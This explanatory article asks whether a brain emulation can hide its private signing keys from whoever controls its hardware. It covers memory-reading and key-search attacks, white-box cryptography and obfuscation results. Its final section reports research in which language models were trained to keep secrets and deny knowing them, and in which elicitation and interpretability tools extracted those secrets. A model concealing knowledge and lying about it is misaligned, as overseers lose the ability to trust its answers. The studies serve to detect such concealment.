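# Whether an upload's private cryptographic keys are exposed to whoever controls the hardware it runs on

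## What is an upload's private key, and who counts as its host?

An upload, also called a brain emulation or digital person, is a mind run as software on a computer, for instance by scanning a brain and emulating it. To hold property, sign a contract or talk in confidence, an upload would need cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers. These would be stored in the memory of a computer that someone else, the host, may control. Whoever controls a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory, so an upload could apparently keep no secrets from its host.

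*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the behaviour is a simulation, such as a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would contain the trace of the memory itself, or report that there was none. So if an upload remembers a password, the password exists somewhere in the machine as data.

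No one has yet uploaded a person. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small animals such as the fruit fly. Mouse and human work was still at proof of concept, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. A map of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026), set off a wave of online demonstrations. Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

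### What the keys are for

The keys that matter here come in pairs. The private key is a secret number that lets its holder sign or decrypt messages. The matching public key, which the holder can give to anyone, lets other people check those signatures or encrypt messages to the holder. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but computing the private key from the public one is infeasible on today's computers if the keys are large enough. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and the check fails if even one letter of the message is changed after signing.

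The most basic use an upload named Ada would have for a private key is to prove who she is. This is harder for her than for a human because a copy of her would have the same voice and memories, so no question about her past could tell them apart. If each copy made a new key pair after the split and registered the public key, a signature would show which of them was speaking. Registration matters as much as the mathematics. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that a verifier needs assurance that a public key belongs to the person who claims it, usually through a certificate signed by a trusted authority. Without that assurance, a forger could claim someone else's name without breaking the cryptography.

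In Bitcoin, a valid signature authorises a payment, so whoever can produce one has practical control of the coins. Contracts depend on what NIST, the American standards agency, calls non-repudiation. The recipient of a signed document can use the signature to show a third party that it came from the holder of the key, and the signer cannot easily disown it later. This protects the people who deal with Ada, but it also means that if a host signs with her key, she is the one who has to explain the signature.

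Ada would need a second key pair for private messages, because NIST forbids using a signature key for anything else. Her correspondents would encrypt messages with the public key, and she would decrypt them with the private key. Someone who stole her signing key could sign messages as Ada from then on. With her decryption key, a thief could read messages they intercepted, possibly including old ones they had saved.

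### A signature worked by hand

The Schnorr signature is simple enough to compute on paper. *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1* (Wuille, Nick and Ruffing, 2020) describes the version that Bitcoin uses. The example below has the same structure but uses much smaller numbers. Most of the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder.

Ada's private key is x = 7. To get her public key, she raises 2 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Since 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, her public key is 13. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is done modulo 11. Ada wants to sign a promise to pay ten coins to a human acquaintance, Ben.

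1. She picks a secret one-time number, k = 8, and computes R = 2⁸ modulo 23, which is 3.
2. She feeds R, her public key and the text of the promise into a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles any input into a number of fixed size. The result is the challenge. Suppose it is e = 5.
3. She computes the response s = k + e·x = 8 + 5·7 = 43, which leaves 10 modulo 11.

The signature is the pair R = 3 and s = 10. Ben repeats the hash to get e = 5, then checks whether 2ˢ equals R times the public key to the power e, modulo 23. Both 2¹⁰ and 3 × 13⁵ leave 12, so he accepts the signature without Ada ever sending him 7 or 8. The check works because 2 to the power k + e·x equals 2ᵏ multiplied by (2ˣ)ᵉ.

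In this exchange, k hides the private key x. Ben knows s and e, but the equation s = k + e·x still has two unknowns. If he learns that k was 8, he has 10 = 8 + 5x modulo 11, and only x = 7 fits. Reusing k also reveals the key. If Ada signs another message with k = 8 and the challenge is 1, her response is 8 + 7 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Anyone can see that both signatures have the same R and subtract the second response from the first to get 6 = 4x modulo 11, which again only x = 7 fits.

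NIST's elliptic-curve scheme has the same weakness, so NIST requires a new k for every signature, protected as carefully as the private key and destroyed after use. Wuille and colleagues require a k that an attacker cannot predict even in part. These requirements apply to Ada's machine as much as to Ada, because a host that can restore her to her state before she signed may be able to make an old k appear again.

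Real keys are about 256 bits long (up to 78 decimal digits) and use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 2. NIST puts their strength at about 128 bits, so an attacker with only the public key would need roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, compared with ten guesses for Ada's toy key. A longer key doesn't protect against a host that can read memory, since reading a 78-digit number takes the same effort as reading a single digit.

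### Who controls the machine

An upload's host may be more than one party, because a computer is a stack of layers and different parties may control different ones. Whoever controls a layer can usually inspect and alter what runs above it.

| Layer | What it governs | In a rented data centre | On a machine Ada owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The emulation software and Ada's own state | Ada, or the firm that runs her | Ada |
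| Operating system | Memory, files and user accounts | Ada or that firm, if the rental is a whole virtual machine; otherwise the provider | Ada |
| Virtualisation layer | The division of one physical machine into several virtual ones | The provider | Ada, if she uses one |
| Firmware | Start-up and remote management | The provider, with manufacturers' code | Ada, with manufacturers' code |
| Physical hardware | Memory modules, disks, cables, power | The provider's staff | Whoever can enter the room |
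| Chip maker | The processor's design, its internal code and any secret keys built into it | The manufacturer | The same manufacturer |

Root access is full administrative control of an operating system. A tenant in a data centre often has it, and it can give a false sense of possession. Ada may have root access on her virtual machine and still be unable to reach the provider's virtualisation layer beneath it.

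If Ada buys the machine, she controls more of the system but still depends on other people. Somebody has to install it, keep the power on and replace failed disks, and because Ada has no body, she must hire someone or trust a friend to do it. A burglar, or an official with a warrant, can take over the hardware in an afternoon, whoever owns it. So "host" here means anyone with actual control through the administrator account, the virtualisation layer or the physical hardware, and there may be several hosts at once. The chip maker is an odder case because it usually has no access to a running machine, but it decided years earlier what the processor would do, and Ada has to rely on it unless she can make chips.

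Ben may rent a server in the same building on the same terms, but his position is far better because he keeps his private key on a card in his pocket. He reads a contract on his own phone, decides, signs it there, and sends only the result to the server. The provider can read every byte he stores and will find the equivalent of 3 and 10, but never the 7. If the provider restores his server to an earlier state, Ben still remembers what has happened since.

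Ada's key is on the host, and so are her reading of the contract, her decision to sign it and her memory of signing. She could put the key on another machine, but then she would need a way to convince that machine that a request comes from her, and whatever she used for that would be on the host too. Ada and Ben use the same cryptography but differ in where their minds are. An upload whose computer sat inside a robot body that she guarded herself would be nearly as well protected as Ben.

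### Three harms

A host might do several things that are easy to confuse, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

Reading the key has the most lasting effect. A host that learns the number 7 can sign as Ada from any computer, long after she has moved to another provider. She may never find out, because copying the number leaves the original in place. If she does find out, she can withdraw the public key and register a new one, but that won't make her old letters secret again.

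A host may also be able to use the key without reading it. Suppose Ada's key, the 7, sits in a separate chip that computes responses and never releases the key. If Ada approves a payment of ten coins, the host can alter the message on its way to the chip so that the chip signs for a thousand. The host can also leave the message alone and feed Ada false news until signing seems sensible to her. Either way, the signature passes every test because it is real. The host loses this power when it loses access to Ada and the chip, whereas a host that has the key itself can still sign.

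A host can also copy and rewind an upload. A snapshot is a saved copy of the full state of a running program, and a host that has one of Ada can start a second Ada with everything the first had, including any key in her memory. To rewind her, the host restores an earlier snapshot and runs it again, perhaps with different inputs. For example, if the host disliked Ada's answer to a proposal, it could restore her to the moment before she heard it and word the proposal differently. The host can do this without understanding the snapshot's contents.

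People who write about uploads have mostly worried about copying. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of emulated minds, or "ems". Some let anyone copy and run them, but most fear "mind-theft", which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The last two are close to the harms a stolen key would cause. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, considered the risks to society, which they argued depend on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. If processor time is easy to steal, emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics, but if owners can enforce their rights in it, emulation looks comparatively safe. They leaned tentatively towards thinking that the computers could be secured.

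The computer scientist Paul Christiano comes closest to addressing the question about keys in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). He starts from the fear that someone else who controls the hardware could take an upload's code and run many copies in horrible conditions. He would like uploads to have a private virtual home where they can, among other things, verify signatures and hold encrypted conversations. He proposes to build it by scrambling the program so that the host can run it but not look inside, possibly scrambling only a small controller that supervises an encrypted mind. He treats protection against copying and rewinding as a separate right that needs separate machinery. He does not expect most uploads to have either protection, because of the expense, and hopes they will be able to feel secure for other reasons.

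## How does the host read a key from memory?

The argument that Ada cannot hide a key from her host has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To sign a message, an ordinary processor needs the private key in plaintext, which means readable, unencrypted form.
2. The host can read everything in the machine's memory and in the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on.
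3. So the host can read the key.

On an ordinary computer both premises are true, or very nearly. When Ada signed her promise to Ben, the machine computed 8 + 5·7, so it had to have both the 7 and the 8, which reveals the 7.

Cryptographers who think Ada could keep a secret mostly dispute premise 1. If a processor could compute her signatures from an encrypted or scrambled form of the key, the host could read every byte in the machine without learning the key itself. Chip makers have instead challenged premise 2 by building processors designed to keep out their own administrators.

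### Reading the memory

How a host reads the memory depends on which layer of the machine it controls. It is easiest for an administrator with root access to the operating system that Ada runs on. Operating systems normally stop one program from reading another's memory, but they make an exception for debuggers, the tools programmers use to inspect a program while it runs. On Linux, a debugger requests the contents of another program's memory from the operating system, which ordinarily grants the request if it comes from root. The administrator doesn't have to break any security protections, and Ada may have no way of noticing.

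A host that controls the virtualisation layer doesn't need an account on Ada's operating system. It can pause her whole virtual machine, write the memory and registers to a file, and start the machine again. Data centres have ordinary reasons to do this, such as making backups or moving a customer to different hardware. As a test, Müller, Freiling and Dewald (2011), in *TRESOR Runs Encryption Securely Outside RAM*, ran Linux with an encrypted disk inside a virtual machine, copied the machine's memory from outside, and recovered the disk's key with existing search tools. Ada might notice after such a pause that her clock had jumped, but the host also controls the clock.

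Someone with access to the hardware can also plug in a device to read memory. To save the processor work, computers let some devices copy data to and from memory directly, which is called direct memory access. *TRESOR-HUNT* (Blass and Robertson, 2012) lists FireWire, Thunderbolt and ExpressCard among the connections that gave devices this access, and mentions password-recovery kits that already exploited it. Newer machines can confine each device to its own part of memory, but the host's software sets those limits, so they can protect the host from a stranger's device but not Ada from the host.

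Turning off a computer doesn't immediately erase the keys in its memory, so it may not protect them from a burglar or an official who has the machine but no password. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the computer keeps refreshing it. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) showed in *Lest We Remember* that the charge leaks more slowly than most people assumed. They tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, the computer whose memory faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35. They then cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of air duster. Fewer than 1% of the bits had typically decayed after ten minutes without power. One module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost 0.17% of its bits.

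This leaves plenty of time to move the chips to another computer and start that computer with a tiny program that copies the chips' contents to a disk. The newer chips in the test lost their contents faster than the older ones, so the times for today's hardware may be shorter. A data centre would have little reason to do this, since it can copy the memory while the machine is running. The experiment matters more if Ada owns her machine and plans to cut the power when she hears someone at the door.

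### Finding the key

The host now has a copy of the memory, in which a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes out of many billions. Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys*, pointed out that a good key stands out because it is random. Some bytes appear far more often than others in text and program code, while every byte is equally likely in a key. A program can therefore look for a key by scanning for short stretches of unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable data is. Tech Monitor reported their estimate that searching a 40-gigabyte disk this way would take 40 minutes.

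Searching memory for random-looking data produces false alarms because compressed files look random too, as Halderman and colleagues noted. An upload would probably cause more false alarms, because most of its memory would hold measurements of the connections in a brain, and the last digits of those measurements might look as random as any key.

The host can do better by checking each number in memory against Ada's public key, which only her private key will match. In the toy example, it would raise 2 to the power of each number and see whether the remainder was 13. A gigabyte contains about 268 million places where a key could start, assuming that keys start only at every fourth byte, as they commonly do. At ten thousand tests a second, a single processor would test them all in about seven and a half hours, and the host could divide the work among any number of processors.

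That method fails if even one bit of the key has decayed, so Halderman and colleagues developed another for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting disks and messages. AES first expands a 16-byte key into eleven "round keys", 176 bytes in all. A fixed rule determines every byte after the first 16 from earlier bytes. Most programs do the expansion once and leave the result in memory to save time. The search program moves through memory one byte at a time, treats the next 176 bytes as if they were an expanded key, and counts how many bits break the rule. About half of them do in random data, but almost none do in a real expanded key, even after some decay.

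The same redundancy lets an attacker repair a damaged key. DES, an older cipher, is the simplest example because its expansion copies each bit of the key about 14 times. Decaying memory cells nearly always fall to a value the attacker can predict. If that value is 0, a few surviving 1s among the 14 copies are enough to show that the original bit was a 1. The rule for AES is more complicated, but Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when a tenth of its bits had decayed. Their automated attack on BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, took about 25 minutes on a laptop with two gigabytes of memory.

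Signature keys often come in a standard format with recognisable bytes at the start. Halderman and colleagues searched a web server's memory for those bytes and found several copies of its private key, with no false positives. A host that knows which program Ada signs with can skip the search. It can use a debugger to stop the program just as it multiplies by the key, and then read the key.

Suppose that Ada memorises the digits of her key instead of keeping them in a file. The key would then be spread across the connection strengths of her emulated brain, and none of these searches would find it. But she can't do arithmetic on 78-digit numbers in her head any better than Ben can. To sign anything, she would have to pass the digits to a program, which would put them in memory in plaintext.

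### Defences that work against a thief

Programmers have several ways to protect keys in memory, and they are worth using. Each relies on the attacker being limited in some way, such as having only the disk, a damaged copy of the memory, or a few minutes with the machine, but a host may have none of these limits.

The most common defence is to encrypt the key with a second key, so that someone who steals the disk can't use the signing key. But to sign, the machine has to decrypt the signing key with the second key, which the host can take. Encrypting the second key requires a third, which the host can also take. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003), in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, describe this regress and conclude that encrypting the data isn't enough and that the computation itself must be private. Ben can end the regress by memorising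 a password, but Ada's memory is on the host, which can read any password she memorises.

Ada could also split her key into pieces, storing her 7 as a 3 in one place and a 4 in another. She wouldn't have to put them back together to sign, because the machine can compute 8 + 5·3 + 5·4 = 43, the same response as before. So premise 1 is, strictly speaking, too strong, because the machine can sign without the whole key ever appearing in one place. But it still needs numbers from which anyone can easily work out the key, and a host that reads the 3 and the 4 can add them.

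Scattering a key through memory helps against an attacker who gets only part of the memory. Halderman and colleagues suggest a stronger version for keys that are not in use, masking the key with a number computed from a large block of random data. If a few bits of the block decay while the power is off, the attacker cannot feasibly work out which ones. The host's copy has no decayed bits, so the host can recompute the number exactly. Splitting the key between machines with different owners protects it better, because no single host can then read all the pieces.

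Ada could also erase the key after each use. A thief who arrives at a random moment will then probably find nothing, if the program has overwritten every copy. Copies are easy to miss, though. Halderman and colleagues found that two versions of Apple's operating system kept several copies of the user's login password in memory. Erasing also can't protect a key while it is in use, and the host can wait until Ada signs something. If she wants to sign again tomorrow with the same key, she must rebuild it from something that will also be on the machine.

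Erasure works better with a key that changes. Claessens and colleagues describe signature schemes in which the public key stays the same while the private key is updated at regular intervals by a calculation that can't feasibly be reversed. A thief who steals today's key therefore can't forge a signature dated last month, but a host with a snapshot from last month can find that month's key in it.

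Müller and colleagues' system, TRESOR, was a more ambitious attempt to keep a disk's encryption key out of memory altogether. It stored the key in four registers that the processor provides for debugging. On a 64-bit machine these hold 256 bits in total, the length of the longest AES key. The processor did all the encryption internally and recomputed the expanded key for every 16-byte block. It ignored interrupts while it encrypted each block, which took about half a microsecond, so that the operating system could not save the registers to memory partway through. Surprisingly, this was as fast as ordinary disk encryption.

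Müller and colleagues then searched the memory of their test machine. With ordinary encryption, they found the entire 32-byte key. With TRESOR, they never found more than three bytes of it in a row, which would be expected by chance. They could not examine every state the operating system might enter, but the result is good evidence that TRESOR would defeat an attacker who steals the memory chips or uses a device that can only read memory.

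Blass and Robertson got around it the following year with an attack that took seconds. Their device used direct memory access, which allows writing as well as reading, to plant a small piece of code in the operating system. The processor ran this code with full privileges, and the code copied the key from the registers into memory, where the device read it.

Ada's host would not need such a device. Müller and colleagues warn that TRESOR is insecure inside a virtual machine, because the virtualisation layer keeps the guest's registers in its own memory. They also accept that anyone who can add code to the core of the operating system can read the key. Administrators can usually add such code. Some later processors encrypt a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, which protects much more data than four registers could hold.

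### The malicious host

Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1990s for mobile agents, programs that a user would send across the internet to run on other people's computers. An agent might visit several airlines' computers, compare fares, book a seat and return. It was fairly clear how an airline could protect its computer from a harmful agent, but protecting the agent from the airline looked much harder. This became known as the malicious host problem.

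*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) gives an example of a host changing an agent's data. An agent looking for two seats visits an airline, which changes the two to a hundred before the agent moves on to a cheaper rival. The agent books a hundred seats on the rival's flight, so later customers find it full and have to come back to the first airline.

They listed several goals that they thought no one could achieve on an untrusted host. One was for an agent to carry a key that it could use there. "Someone will peek," they wrote. An agent could carry the key encrypted, but then somebody would have to trust the host with the master key. They also thought it impossible to tell an agent from its clone, because agents do not carry keys. Ada hoped to solve this problem by giving each copy of herself a key.

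They advised that the agent only reserve the seats and that the user pay for them separately, with a key the agent never carries. They also wanted the agent to make its important decisions on a neutral machine that its owner trusts. Both suggestions are sensible for an agent whose owner is somewhere else. Ada is her own owner, so she has nowhere else to keep the key unless she can find a second machine she trusts.

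In 1999, Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack wrote a paper about smart cards and other devices that must keep secrets from the people who hold them. Schneier (2021) recalled that paper in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, after a group of hackers claimed to have obtained keys that decrypt the console's built-in software. He doesn't think anyone can build a hack-proof computer, especially one that hackers physically possess.

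Like Sony, Ada needs a secret to stay hidden inside a device that someone else owns. Schneier's pessimism rests on a long record of failures, which is good evidence but not proof that every such device must fail. The console also shows that premise 2 does not hold automatically. Sony designed it so that its owners could not simply read its memory, and the hackers had to find a way in. On an ordinary server, Ada's host can read the memory directly.

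In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin disputed the claim that an agent can't keep a secret without special hardware. They accepted that the host sees everything the agent carries, but argued that it need not be able to understand it. They proposed computing with encrypted functions. As Claessens and colleagues explain it, a user encrypts a function and sends it to the host. The host applies the encrypted function to its own data, without learning what the function is, and returns an encrypted result, which the user decrypts.

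Ada's signature shows how this could be possible. Some encryption schemes let anyone add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the host has an encrypted 8, an encrypted 7 and the public challenge, 5. It adds the encrypted 7 to the encrypted 8 five times and gets an encrypted 43, which is Ada's response before she takes the remainder. The host never sees the 7 in plaintext, so premise 1 is false for this calculation. Sander and Tschudin's methods worked for polynomials, which are formulas built from additions and multiplications.

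The result is still encrypted, however, so Ben can't check the signature. An agent's owner could decrypt it at home, but if Ada kept the decryption key with her, the host could read that key and use it to decrypt the 7 as well. The alternative is to design the function to output plaintext. Claessens and colleagues report an objection to this: a host that can see the output can run the function again on any input it likes. If the function signs messages, the host can then sign whatever it wants without learning the key. Sander and Tschudin had anticipated this abuse and suggested building limits into the signing function itself. *Secure Transactions with Mobile Agents in Hostile Environments* (2000) provided a construction for this based on the RSA signature scheme.

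## Can software hide a key from the machine that runs it?

Streaming services, pay-television companies and banks have much the same problem as Ada, because they send out software containing keys to run on phones and set-top boxes that belong to other people. In 2002, Chow, Eisen and colleagues called ordinary cryptographic software "totally insecure" when a hostile user controls the machine, and proposed rewriting it to hide the key (*White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*). This approach, white-box cryptography, assumes that the host can see every instruction and every number, and is meant to make premise 1 false using only code.

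### Dissolving a key in tables

Chow and colleagues demonstrated the idea on AES, which encrypts data in rounds. Each round combines every byte of the message with a byte of the round key, swaps the result for another byte according to a fixed public rule, and mixes the bytes together. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a programmer can compute in advance what each one becomes and store the 256 answers in a table. The finished program looks up answers in the table and never handles the key byte.

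On its own, such a table hides very little. Suppose one step of a toy cipher adds a secret digit, 7, and keeps the last digit of the sum. Its table for the inputs 0 to 9 is 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the first entry is the key. To hide the key, a programmer can relabel the ten digits at random, write the table's answers in the new labels, and build the next table to accept those labels. The first table might then be 2, 9, 4, 0, 7, 5, 1, 8, 3, 6. For any key, some relabelling would produce this list, so the list is equally compatible with every key, and a host that studies this table alone learns nothing about which one was used.

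However, the host also has the other tables. Each table must undo the relabelling of the one before, so joining two adjacent tables cancels the labels between them. Each relabelling can also cover only a small part of the data, because relabelling all 16 bytes at once would take a table with 2¹²⁸ entries. An algebraic attack exploits both weaknesses by joining tables, treating the remaining labels as unknowns, and solving for them using the publicly known structure of AES. In 2004 cryptanalysts extracted the whole key from Chow and colleagues' design in at most about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage. Researchers continued to publish and break new designs for standard ciphers over the next two decades.

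Algebraic attacks take skill, because the attacker has to understand the design. Differential computation analysis, which dates from 2016, needs much less. It adapts an older attack on smart cards, in which the attacker measures how much power the card draws while it encrypts. On software the attacker can record the computation itself:

1. Run the program on many known inputs, perhaps a thousand, and record the values it reads and writes.
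2. Guess one byte of the key. For each input, work out one bit that an ordinary AES program with that key byte would have computed early on.
3. Sort the recordings into two piles, according to whether that bit is 0 or 1, and compare the piles' averages at every moment of the run.
4. Repeat for all 256 guesses. A wrong guess sorts the recordings more or less at random, so the averages come out nearly equal. With the right guess they usually differ somewhere, because small relabellings seldom remove every trace of the original bit.

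A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the attacker makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

According to Charlès and Udovenko (2025), in *S5*, the attack broke the early designs, and designers turned to masking, which splits each intermediate value into random pieces, much as Ada might split her 7 into a 3 and a 4. In 2024 a new attack broke the last masking scheme that had resisted both the statistical and the algebraic methods. Charlès and Udovenko propose combining masking with dummy computations shuffled in among the real ones. Any defence of this kind depends on random numbers, but a program that asks the machine for them may get whatever the host chooses, including the same number every time.

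### The WhibOx contests

Cryptographers have run a public contest, WhibOx (2024), four times to test how long white-box programs withstand attack. Designers submit source code with a key built into it, and attackers download the code and try to extract the key. The 2017 and 2019 editions used AES, and the next two used ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme standardised by NIST.

| Edition | Target | Entries | Unbroken at the end of the contest | Longest survival |
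|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 0 | Almost 5 days |

Ada wants to sign, so the last two rows matter most to her. In 2024 the leading attackers, a team from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and an independent researcher, extracted 46 of the 47 keys. They had also entered as designers and couldn't attack their own work under the rules, so they must have broken everything they were allowed to attack. Many entries were probably weak, since anyone could submit one anonymously, and companies may keep their best designs to themselves. On the other hand, the winning attackers got $600, and a host that wanted Ada's property might put in more effort than they did.

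Signatures are harder to protect than AES partly because each one needs a one-time number k. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (2022), a talk on the 2021 contest, notes that a white-box program has no reliable source of randomness, so it must compute k from the message. The same message then always gives the same k, which lets the host set up the reuse of k that NIST forbids.

Suppose Ada's signing program works this way and the host runs it on her promise to Ben. As before, k is 8, the challenge is 5 and the response is 10. The host runs the program again on the same promise, but changes the challenge in memory from 5 to 1 after the program has computed k. The response is now 4, and the host can calculate x = 7 from the two responses, as in the earlier example of a reused k. ECDSA uses a slightly different formula with the same flaw. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* also describes a much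 simpler attack. The contest rules suggested using a standard mathematics library, so an attacker could log the numbers that passed in and out of the library and search the log for the key.

Even an unbreakable white-box design would leave Ada with two problems. Someone has to build the program from the plaintext key, and if she does that on the host's machine, the host can read the key during the build. She would have to build it somewhere safe before she moved in. And, as with Sander and Tschudin's encrypted functions, the host could still use the program to sign a contract the host had written.

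### The impossibility theorem

White-box designers have a poor record, but this doesn't prove that the next design will fail. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked more generally whether any method could scramble every program so thoroughly that its code was useful only for running it.

They called such a method an obfuscator and required three things of it. The scrambled program must compute the same function as the original. It must not be too much larger or slower. And the scrambled code must not let anyone feasibly work out anything they couldn't also work out from a "virtual black box", a sealed machine that accepts inputs and returns outputs. This would be ideal for Ada, because a host holding her scrambled signing program would learn no more about her key than Ben does from asking for signatures.

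Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists, by describing programs that it could not hide. The proof starts with two programs, here called the lock and the tester, which share two secret numbers, say 482 and 907.

1. The lock returns 907 if its input is 482. On any other input it returns 0.
2. The tester takes a program as its input. It runs that program on 482, and if the answer is 907 it outputs a further secret, say Ada's 7. Otherwise it outputs 0.
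3. Someone who has the code of both, scrambled or not, gives the lock to the tester as input. The scrambled lock still turns 482 into 907, because scrambling may not change what a program computes. So the tester outputs 7.
4. Someone who can only query the two as sealed machines has no code to give to the tester. They would have to guess 482 to get anything out of the lock, or write a program of their own that happens to return 907 on 482.

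Someone who can only query the sealed machines could find three-digit secrets by trial and error. With 256-bit secrets, virtually every query would return 0. The scrambled code therefore reveals a secret that querying the sealed machines does not, which the obfuscator was supposed to prevent.

Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one with a switch. The combined program behaves as the lock when the switch is set to 0 and as the tester when it is set to 1. Anyone with the code can set one copy to 0, feed it to another copy set to 1, and read the answer.

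This left a difficulty with circuits, which are programs that accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the scrambled lock might be too long to fit into the tester. Barak and colleagues redesigned the tester so that nobody has to feed in the whole lock. It now supplies the bits of 482 in encrypted form, carries out any single logical operation on encrypted bits, and outputs a secret if it receives an encryption of 907. Someone with the lock's code can use the tester to run that code on the encrypted 482, one operation at a time, without learning the number, while someone without the code doesn't know which operations to ask for.

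The theorem holds even if the obfuscator may take unlimited time, has to hide only a single bit, or may produce a program that occasionally gives a wrong answer. Barak and colleagues also built signature schemes that are as secure as ordinary ones, but scrambling can't protect their keys. Each signature has three parts: an ordinary signature, the output of an unhideable program on the same message, and the signing key combined with a mask. People who see only signatures can't work out the mask. Anyone who has a program that produces the signatures, however it is scrambled, can recover the unhideable program from it, use that to find the mask, and then recover the key.

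Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program except its inputs and outputs, and that none can protect the key of every secure signature scheme. But the theorem doesn't show that Ada's key is exposed. Their counterexample, which they describe as somewhat contrived, works only because they planted a tester in it. A program that makes Schnorr signatures takes in a message and returns a signature, and nobody has shown that it contains anything like a tester. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out hiding one signing key in one carefully chosen program. Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker definitions of obfuscation to which their proof doesn't apply, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers later built.

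The result is a bigger problem for plans to scramble a whole upload. Ada's mind is an enormous program that can read and run other programs, so it would be difficult to show that no part of it behaves like a tester when given the right code. A signing program of a few hundred lines is much easier to check.

### Keeping the key as a memory

Ada might hope to rely on her own brain being hard to interpret, instead of on scrambled code. Memorising the key's digits isn't enough, since she would still have to pass them to a program to sign. But people can also use some memories that they can't put into words.

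An attacker can often get a password more easily by threatening or hurting its owner than by breaking the encryption. To protect against this, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, planted passwords through implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it. Owners can't give away a password that they don't consciously know. Owano (2012), in *Neuroscience joins cryptography*, compared this to riding a bicycle, which people can do but can't explain.

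The training was a computer game called Serial Interception Sequence Learning. The player presses keys to catch moving objects, which repeatedly follow a hidden sequence that is the password. With practice the player gets better at that sequence than at others, without being able to recite it. To log in, the player plays again with the hidden sequence mixed in among unfamiliar ones. The computer accepts players who do noticeably better on the hidden one.

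This protects a human because the attacker has only one copy of the person. A prisoner can't recite the sequence, gets tired, and may start to learn any false sequence the attacker tries. Ada's host can restore her from a snapshot before each test, so earlier tests neither tire her nor teach her anything. If the host only wants to log in as Ada, it doesn't need to learn the sequence. It can have a copy of her play the game and forward the keys she presses.

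The host could probably extract the sequence too. Suppose the password is 30 presses on six keys. There are about 2 × 10²³ sequences of that length, far too many to try, but only 6⁴ = 1,296 fragments of four presses. The host could test a fresh copy of her on each fragment a hundred times, or 129,600 very short games in total, note which fragments she plays unusually well, and chain those together by their overlaps. Four presses might be too few for her practice to show, but a host that can run copies side by side could still test all 46,656 fragments of six presses.

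A planted sequence also serves a different purpose from a private key. The computer that checks it has to store it, or something derived from it, and if that computer belongs to the host, the host can read the sequence. Ada also can't sign with only a feel for the sequence. She would have to turn her performance into an exact 256-bit number, which would then be stored in memory like any other key.

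### Reading secrets out of a trained network

Nobody can yet test whether the host could read the digits of a memorised key from Ada's brain while she kept them to herself, because no emulated human brain exists. The nearest measurements come from language models, whose knowledge is also spread over many connection strengths. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained several models to use a secret but deny knowing it when asked. Some hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Others followed a coded instruction hidden in the prompt, or gave advice suited to a woman (or to a man) while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques.

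The most successful techniques changed the text the model was given to continue, without looking inside the network. The researchers either wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it finish the sentence, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. With these techniques, the guesser scored over 95% on both the hidden instruction and the user's gender. With only the model's ordinary answers to direct questions, it had scored about 13% on the instruction and 50% on the gender, which is chance level. The secret word was much harder to extract, and no technique in the main comparison scored above about 7% on direct questions.

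Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words gave mixed results. On direct questions, they raised the score for gender to 87% but reached only about 4% for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the word, so there is often nothing in its activity to find. When the researchers asked the same models for hints, which the models can't give without using the word, the tools raised the guesser's score from 42% to about 85%. Ada would be in a similar position. A number might be hard to find while she isn't thinking about it, but she has to think about it to use it.

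Researchers have since improved on these results. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. Although its training included no activity from the secret-keeping models, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of this kind. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. By July 2026, *Retrieval is Enough* had reported a method that needs no such training and names the secret word about as well as a trained reader.

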